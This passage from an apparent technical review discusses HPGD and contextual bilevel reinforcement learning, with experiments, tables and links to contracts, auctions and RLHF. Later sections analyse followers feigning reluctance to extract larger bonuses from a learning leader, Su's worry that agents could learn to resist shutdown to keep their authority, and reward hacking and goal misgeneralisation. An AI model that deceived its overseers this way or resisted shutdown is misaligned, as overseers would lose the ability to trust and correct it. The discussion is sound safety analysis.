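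The leader wants the follower to pass through a marked cell in the bottom-left room. It can spread penalties over the grid, up to a total of 0.2, and loses β in reward for each unit it uses. One of the follower's two goals is easy for the leader, since the shortest path to it already runs through that room. For the other goal, the leader has to block a corridor at the top to force a detour. Using no penalties is a local optimum, because a small penalty lowers the leader's reward without diverting the follower.

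Thoma and colleagues compare HPGD with two alternatives. One is Adaptive Model Design (AMD), Chen and colleagues' method for a single MDP, which computes the hypergradient exactly. They modified it to draw a new context at each update. Zero-order search needs no knowledge of the follower at all. It draws a random direction z, measures the leader's loss f at x and at x + uz for a small u, and uses

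z · ( f(x + uz) − f(x) ) / u

as its gradient estimate. This takes two trained followers per update instead of one.

They ran all three methods with ten random seeds in each of nine settings. The leader's average payoffs were as follows, with higher numbers better:

| λ | β | HPGD | AMD | Zero-order search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 1 | **0.91** | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| 0.001 | 3 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
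| 0.001 | 5 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 0.003 | 1 | 0.95 | **1.00** | 0.91 |
| 0.003 | 3 | **0.73** | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| 0.003 | 5 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 1.17 | **1.28** | 1.15 |
| 0.005 | 3 | 1.01 | **1.13** | 1.02 |
| 0.005 | 5 | 0.87 | **0.97** | 0.79 |

HPGD alone is best in two settings and AMD alone in four. The other three are ties for first place, though in one of them HPGD is slightly behind the other two methods. HPGD wins its two settings by more than 0.3 each, while AMD's leads over HPGD are between 0.05 and 0.12. Thoma and colleagues say the methods perform equally in most cases, which is a little generous to HPGD. At λ = 0.005, the standard errors for HPGD and AMD are at most 0.011, so AMD's lead there is not noise.

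The paper's main figures show the setting λ = 0.001, β = 1, which the authors say they chose to display HPGD's escape from a local optimum. In that setting, HPGD left the no-penalty solution after about 5,000 updates, used the whole penalty budget and blocked the upper corridor. AMD used 38% of the budget and zero-order search 26%, and neither diverted the follower on its way to the harder goal. Each HPGD update used 10,000 steps of the follower's behaviour, so the escape took about 50 million steps.

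The authors attribute the escape to the noise in HPGD's gradient, which can push x out of a shallow optimum that exact gradient steps would not escape. This is plausible, but they don't test it, which they could have done by, for instance, adding noise to AMD's gradient. Zero-order search is also noisy, yet it stayed near the local optimum. HPGD's results in this setting also varied a lot. Its standard error of 0.088 over ten seeds implies a standard deviation of about 0.28, so some runs probably did much worse than the average.

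Over all nine settings, HPGD took 17 hours of computing time, AMD 40 and zero-order search 2. HPGD needs less information than AMD and runs in less than half the time, which supports the case for sampling the hypergradient. But in the time HPGD takes, a leader could run zero-order search about eight times from different starting points and keep the best result. That comparison would be a fairer test of which method finds good incentives, but the experiment doesn't include it.

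### The tax model

The second experiment uses the larger tax model. It has two groups of households, one that cares most about the first good and one that cares most about the second. With ten options for working hours and five consumption levels for each good, a household has 1,250 possible actions at each step. The income tax and the three sales taxes all start at 30%, and the government adjusts them to maximise a discounted sum of social welfare.

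HPGD raised social welfare by about 25%. It quickly increased the income tax. It kept the tax on the second good low because households like that good most on average, and it raised the tax on the third good, which they like least. Zero-order search reached about the same welfare but took more updates, and it did not settle on clearly different taxes for the three goods. Either the differences between sales taxes matter little for welfare in this model, or other taxes compensated for the lack of clear differences. The 25% figure is useful mainly for comparing algorithms, because the welfare formula includes the logarithm of tax revenue and so has no natural zero.

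Thoma and colleagues give λ as 0.2 in the main text and 0.3 in the appendix. They also report runs at 0.1 and 0.3 and find that the final results hardly change, so the discrepancy probably doesn't matter.

In the tax experiment, the households learn by regularised deep Q-learning, which stores the Q-function in a neural network instead of a table. The convergence results for followers don't cover this case. A household's assets can also take any value between −100 and 100, while the proofs assume finitely many states. The experiment is therefore evidence that HPGD can work outside the conditions of Theorem 3.

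## Links to mechanism design, contracts and AI alignment

The two experiments cover reward shaping and taxes. Thoma and colleagues write four other problems in the same form:

| Problem | Leader | Follower | x | Context |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward shaping | A principal | An agent with goals of its own | A bonus for chosen states and actions | The agent's own reward |
| Taxes | A government | A household | Income and sales tax rates | Tastes and productivity |
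| Contracts | A principal who can't see actions | An agent who bears the cost of acting | Payments for observed outcomes | The agent's type, which sets its costs |
| RLHF | Whoever fits the reward model | The AI policy | The reward model | None |
| Mechanism design | The designer | The mechanism's own allocation policy | Weights and boosts | The bidders' rewards |
| Meta-learning | A designer with many tasks in view | An agent learning one task | A reference policy | The task |

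Meta-learning fits least well, because the leader picks a reference policy that suits many tasks rather than changing rewards or transitions. Each follower incurs a penalty for deviating from that policy.

Unlike a bonus, a contract payment comes out of the principal's gain and can depend only on what the principal sees. Suppose a project worth 10 succeeds with probability 0.8 if the agent works hard and 0.4 if it doesn't, and hard work costs the agent 1. A principal that could see the work would pay 1 for it and keep 7 on average. If the principal sees only whether the project succeeds, the payment x for success must satisfy 0.8x − 1 ≥ 0.4x, so x must be at least 2.5. At x = 2.5, the principal pays 2 on average and keeps 6, which is more than the 4 it would keep on average by paying nothing.

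Hidden actions are also a problem for HPGD because it starts some of its sampled trajectories from a particular state and action. A principal who sees only outcomes can't do this, so they can use HPGD to design a contract with hidden actions in a simulator, but not from their own records.

In RLHF, people compare two trajectories and the leader fits a reward model to their choices. The leader usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which people prefer trajectory 0 with probability exp(R₀) / (exp(R₀) + exp(R₁)), where R₀ and R₁ are the total rewards that the reward model assigns to the two trajectories. If R₀ exceeds R₁ by 1, this probability is 73%. The leader picks the reward model's parameters, x, to make the observed choices most likely. The problem has two levels because the trajectories come from the policy that is optimal for that reward model, so changing x changes which trajectories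 people compare. Thoma and colleagues note that the context is "trivial" in standard RLHF, so the main novelty of CB-RL adds nothing there.

### Mechanism design: why bidders tell the truth

In a mechanism, bidders report what they want, and rules determine who gets what and how much each pays. In CB-RL, the follower is the mechanism's decision policy, not the bidders. The bidders only report their rewards, which are the context. This formulation comes from *Automated Design of Affine Maximizer Mechanisms in Dynamic Settings* (Curry, Thoma and colleagues, 2024), which calls the leader and follower "notional" because a single designer controls both.

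The policy maximises

E[ Σₜ ( Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢ(sₜ, aₜ) + b(sₜ, aₜ) ) ].

Here rᵢ is the reward that bidder i reports, the weight wᵢ sets how much that reward counts, and the boost b favours some actions regardless of what the bidders want. A mechanism that maximises this sum and charges the payments below is an affine maximiser. With equal weights and no boosts, it is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, which maximises the bidders' total welfare.

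Bidder i pays

pᵢ = (Bᵢ − Cᵢ) / wᵢ.

Both Bᵢ and Cᵢ leave out bidder i's own term. Bᵢ is the highest value that the rest of the sum could reach, and Cᵢ is the value it reaches under the chosen policy, so the bidder pays for how much its presence reduces the rest of the sum. The bidder's true reward minus pᵢ equals the whole sum, computed with that true reward, minus Bᵢ, all divided by wᵢ. Since the bidder's report can't change Bᵢ, the bidder does best when the mechanism maximises this sum, which is what the mechanism does if the bidder reports truthfully.

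For example, suppose two bidders value a single item at 10 and 6. Under VCG, the higher bidder wins and pays 6. If the designer adds a boost of 8 to the outcome where the item stays unsold, the same bidder wins but pays 8, so the boost works as a reserve price. It raises revenue here, but if the higher value were 7, the item would stay unsold.

Truthful reporting is optimal for every choice of weights and boosts, provided the policy maximises the sum. HPGD could search among these choices for higher revenue, but the truthfulness comes from the class of mechanisms rather than from HPGD. If training leaves the policy short of the maximum by η, bidder i can gain up to η/wᵢ by lying. Truthful reporting remains optimal with an entropy bonus as long as the payments count the bonus as part of the sum, like a boost.

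By Roberts' theorem, only affine maximisers can make truth-telling optimal if there are at least three outcomes and bidders may have any rewards, so restricting the search to this class excludes no truthful mechanisms in that setting. Curry and colleagues also prove that expected revenue is differentiable almost everywhere without an entropy bonus, because a continuous distribution of bidders smooths out the jumps. In their tests on sequential auctions, task scheduling and gridworlds, the mechanisms they found did better than VCG.

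### When the leader's objective is wrong

In the 2024 paper, "incentive alignment" means choosing x so that followers' behaviour serves the leader's objective F. HPGD lowers F whether or not F measures the right thing. In *How AI Learns From Us and From Each Other*, an article for the University of Zurich, Ramponi names comfort, fairness and trustworthiness as qualities that are hard to define as rewards.

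Better incentive design can make a wrong objective more harmful. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats the supplier of a reward model as the leader and a language model as the follower. The language model maximises reward minus a penalty for departing from its base version, so its best response is again a softmax, weighted towards the answers the base version favours. In one example, the base model gives a left-leaning answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10%, and the user values these answers at 1 and 2. If the leader uses those values as the reward, the neutral answer rises only to 23% and the average value to the user is 1.23. If the leader exaggerates them to 0 and 3, the neutral answer rises to 69% and the average value to 1.69.

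Wang and colleagues prove that the best reward between 0 and a cap gives the full cap to answers above a threshold and 0 to those below. The threshold equals the average value the user ends up with. In their tests, GPT-4 rated the shaped answers as good as or better than the baselines' in over 66% of comparisons on average. This figure includes ties, so the share of clear wins may be much lower.

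The exaggeration helps only if the leader is right about the user's preferences. Suppose this user actually values the left-leaning answer at 2 and the neutral one at 1. The base model would have given the user a value of 1.90. Passing on the mistaken preferences lowers that to 1.77, and exaggerating them lowers it to 1.31. The cap limits how far the model can move, which limits both the harm and the benefit.

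Such mistakes are likely, because preference models learn from few examples and training pushes the policy toward whatever they overrate. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) uses a leader–follower game to find these errors. One language model writes an answer, and a second writes an alternative on which an ensemble of preference models will disagree as much as possible. In small experiments with a synthetic judge in place of people, training the two language models increased the number of comparisons they produced on which the ensemble both disagreed and was wrong. People could then label those cases. But the search can miss errors that all the preference models share, and these may be the most dangerous.

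### When followers don't respond as expected

HPGD needs followers who are close to optimal in the real environment. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues, 2026) instead studies an agent who is wrong about how the environment works and a principal who knows the truth. In small random problems, the agent overestimated what it would earn, and the principal promised more than it would have promised a well-informed agent, but paid less and ended up better off.

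A bonus for a rare outcome shows how this can happen. Suppose hard work costs the agent 1 and succeeds 1% of the time, but the agent believes the chance is 20%. A bonus of 6 for success then looks worth 1.20 to the agent, so it works, but it receives only 0.06 on average. The incentives are perfectly aligned by the leader's measure, yet the agent loses an average of 0.94 each time it works.

The principal can exploit the mistake only if it knows what the agent believes. Yılmaz and colleagues found that when it had to learn these beliefs from the agent's choices, even small errors about them could seriously hurt the principal. HPGD would also have trouble, since it estimates the value of each action from what actually happens. An agent perfectly trained on its own beliefs can still have a large oracle error δ.

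An AI agent may also not respond to incentives at all. In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Su (2026) gave two language models 60 office-type tasks with checkable answers under four conditions, for a total of 240 runs. In half the runs, the prompt included a message that the agent's bonus and continued employment depended on success. The small model succeeded on 90% of tasks without this message and 87% with it, which is not a statistically significant difference (p = 0.62). In the other two conditions, Su sent the more valuable tasks to a larger model, allowed it more reasoning, and permitted a retry on every task. The success rate rose to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost.

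The finding that talk of a bonus had no detectable effect is believable but narrow. Three of the four kinds of task were so easy that there was almost no room for improvement, and no bonus was actually paid. The improvement from the larger model isn't evidence of a response to incentives either, since a different and more capable agent did much of the work on the tasks. CB-RL concerns followers who learn under x, and neither model in Su's experiment was learning. A test closer to CB-RL would change the reward during training and measure how much behaviour changes.

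### When followers bargain

The follower in CB-RL takes the leader's decision x as given. A follower who knows that the leader is learning from its behaviour may gain by misbehaving now to get better terms later.

In the earlier bonus example, the leader's best bonus for choosing B was 0.40 for the willing follower and 1.00 for the reluctant one, who preferred A. Suppose the leader faces a single willing follower who copies the choices of a reluctant one:

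| Bonus | Follower's behaviour | Chance of B | Follower's bonus income | Leader's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.40 | Honest | 0.69 | 0.28 | 1.10 |
| 0.40 | Feigned reluctance | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| 1.00 | Feigned reluctance | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

At a bonus of 0.40, the follower loses about 0.2 per round by pretending to be reluctant. HPGD then raises the bonus towards 1.00, where the follower earns about 0.2 more per round than it did when it was honest. The follower therefore gains overall if the higher bonus lasts longer than the climb, and the leader loses more than half its payoff. HPGD can't detect the pretence, because the follower's choices have exactly the same probabilities as those of a truly reluctant follower. The convergence theorem would still hold, but only for the feigned behaviour that the leader observes.

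A large population offers some protection, because one household among millions can hardly move a tax rate and so has little reason to work less this year in the hope of lowering it. The protection disappears if the followers coordinate, or if they are all copies of one AI system and make the same choice.

This kind of manipulation is a known problem in neighbouring fields. Curry and colleagues cite research on auctions in which bidders try to manipulate a designer who learns from them. Affine maximisers prevent lying only when the weights and boosts are fixed before the reports come in. If a designer tunes them to reports from earlier auctions, bidders again have a reason to lie. Wang and colleagues cite research by Buening and others showing that in RLHF, the people who label answers can have an incentive to misreport their preferences, even though the system is supposed to serve them.

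### When followers affect one another

*Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (Wei, Han and Fu, 2026) considers followers who don't interact, but gives the leader a reward that depends on where several of them are at the same time. CB-RL as written averages over followers one by one, so it can't represent such a reward. In the paper's main experiment, the leader pays two robots to visit cells that they would otherwise avoid. Three runs began with the same payments but different robot policies, and ended with leader objectives of 0.07, 8.94 and 1.75. The best run started from policies that already suited the leader, but a leader with real followers can't choose their starting policies.

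Their smaller example shows why the starting point matters. The leader earns 5 if one of two followers changes its destination and 6 if both do. Persuading one follower costs 1 and persuading the other costs 2. The leader does best by paying only the cheaper follower, which leaves 4, while paying both leaves 3. But paying neither is also a stationary point, for the same reason that using no penalties is one in Four-Rooms. Wei and colleagues also assume that followers break ties in the leader's favour.

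HPGD's formulas don't hold if followers interact. The shortcut for ∂ₓA relies on the follower having already optimised its own later choices, but a rival's policy also shifts with x, and that shift directly changes the value of each of the follower's actions. *Bilevel Optimization over Saddle Points of Zero-Sum Markov Games* gives a method for two followers with exactly opposed interests. It penalises the leader's objective by the sum of what each follower could gain by switching to its best reply, which is zero only at equilibrium. An entropy bonus for both followers makes the equilibrium unique for each x. The method provably reaches a stationary point of the leader's original problem, with about as many samples as the best comparable penalty method needs for a single follower.

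Most economic followers are not exact opponents, though, and their games can have several equilibria. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) explains that an agent can treat the others as part of its environment while their behaviour is fixed, but not while they are also learning. HPGD retrains followers after every change of x, and this limit applies during that retraining.

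### When followers can leave

A follower may be able to leave, as when an agent turns down a contract or a household moves abroad. Yılmaz and colleagues handle refusal by adding an action that ends the work, with no pay and no cost. CB-RL could do the same, since the follower's MDP can include an exit, but the leader would then have to know what the follower would get elsewhere. In Four-Rooms the leader only imposes penalties and the follower has no exit, so the experiment can't show how large a penalty a follower would accept before leaving. Affine maximisers guarantee that a truthful bidder doesn't lose on average, though it may lose in a particular run.

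Su's proposed incentives for AI agents include larger budgets and more authority for those that perform well over time. Su worries that these create the opposite problem: an agent would lose these benefits if its operator shut it down, so a capable one could learn to protect its position. Su suggests giving agents little authority at first and making them easy to reset, but adds that none of this corrects a wrong objective.

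### Paying an agent and changing what it wants

A tax or bonus does not change the follower's own goals. The reluctant follower chooses B half the time with a bonus of 1, but only 12% of the time once the bonus ends. In RLHF, by contrast, x is the whole reward and training builds the response to it into the policy, so the trained model keeps behaving that way after the rewards stop.

CB-RL treats both cases alike, since it describes a follower only by its reward and its best policy. This is enough if training produces the best policy in every state. In practice, a system can learn a goal that earns high reward in training but leads to different behaviour in new situations. Wei and colleagues mention this risk, known as goal misgeneralisation, alongside reward hacking, where a system raises its score without doing what the designer intended. CB-RL has no separate variable for the goal a system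 has learned, so it can't distinguish an AI that shares the leader's goal from one that only behaves well under the current reward.

The method of Wang and colleagues is closer to an external incentive than to a change in the model's goals. They mostly test it at inference time, when the reward influences the model's answers without changing its weights. If the reward is removed, the model in their example returns to giving the left-leaning answer 90% of the time.

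### Ramponi on intelligence and cooperation

In her Zurich article, Ramponi writes that "intelligence alone does not guarantee collaboration" and that people must cultivate it deliberately. She bases this on her team's tests of language models in cooperative and competitive games, where stronger reasoning sometimes led to less cooperation. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar pattern in public goods games, where reasoning models became free-riders, leaving others to fund a shared good.

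Her remark is a reason not to expect cooperation to emerge on its own as models improve, but it isn't a forecast of catastrophe. Keeping money in a laboratory game doesn't show that a model would deceive its developers or resist shutdown. Better incentives may not be enough, either. Stronger reasoning should bring a follower closer to its best response, which HPGD needs, but it should also make the follower better at working out when it would benefit from feigning reluctance.
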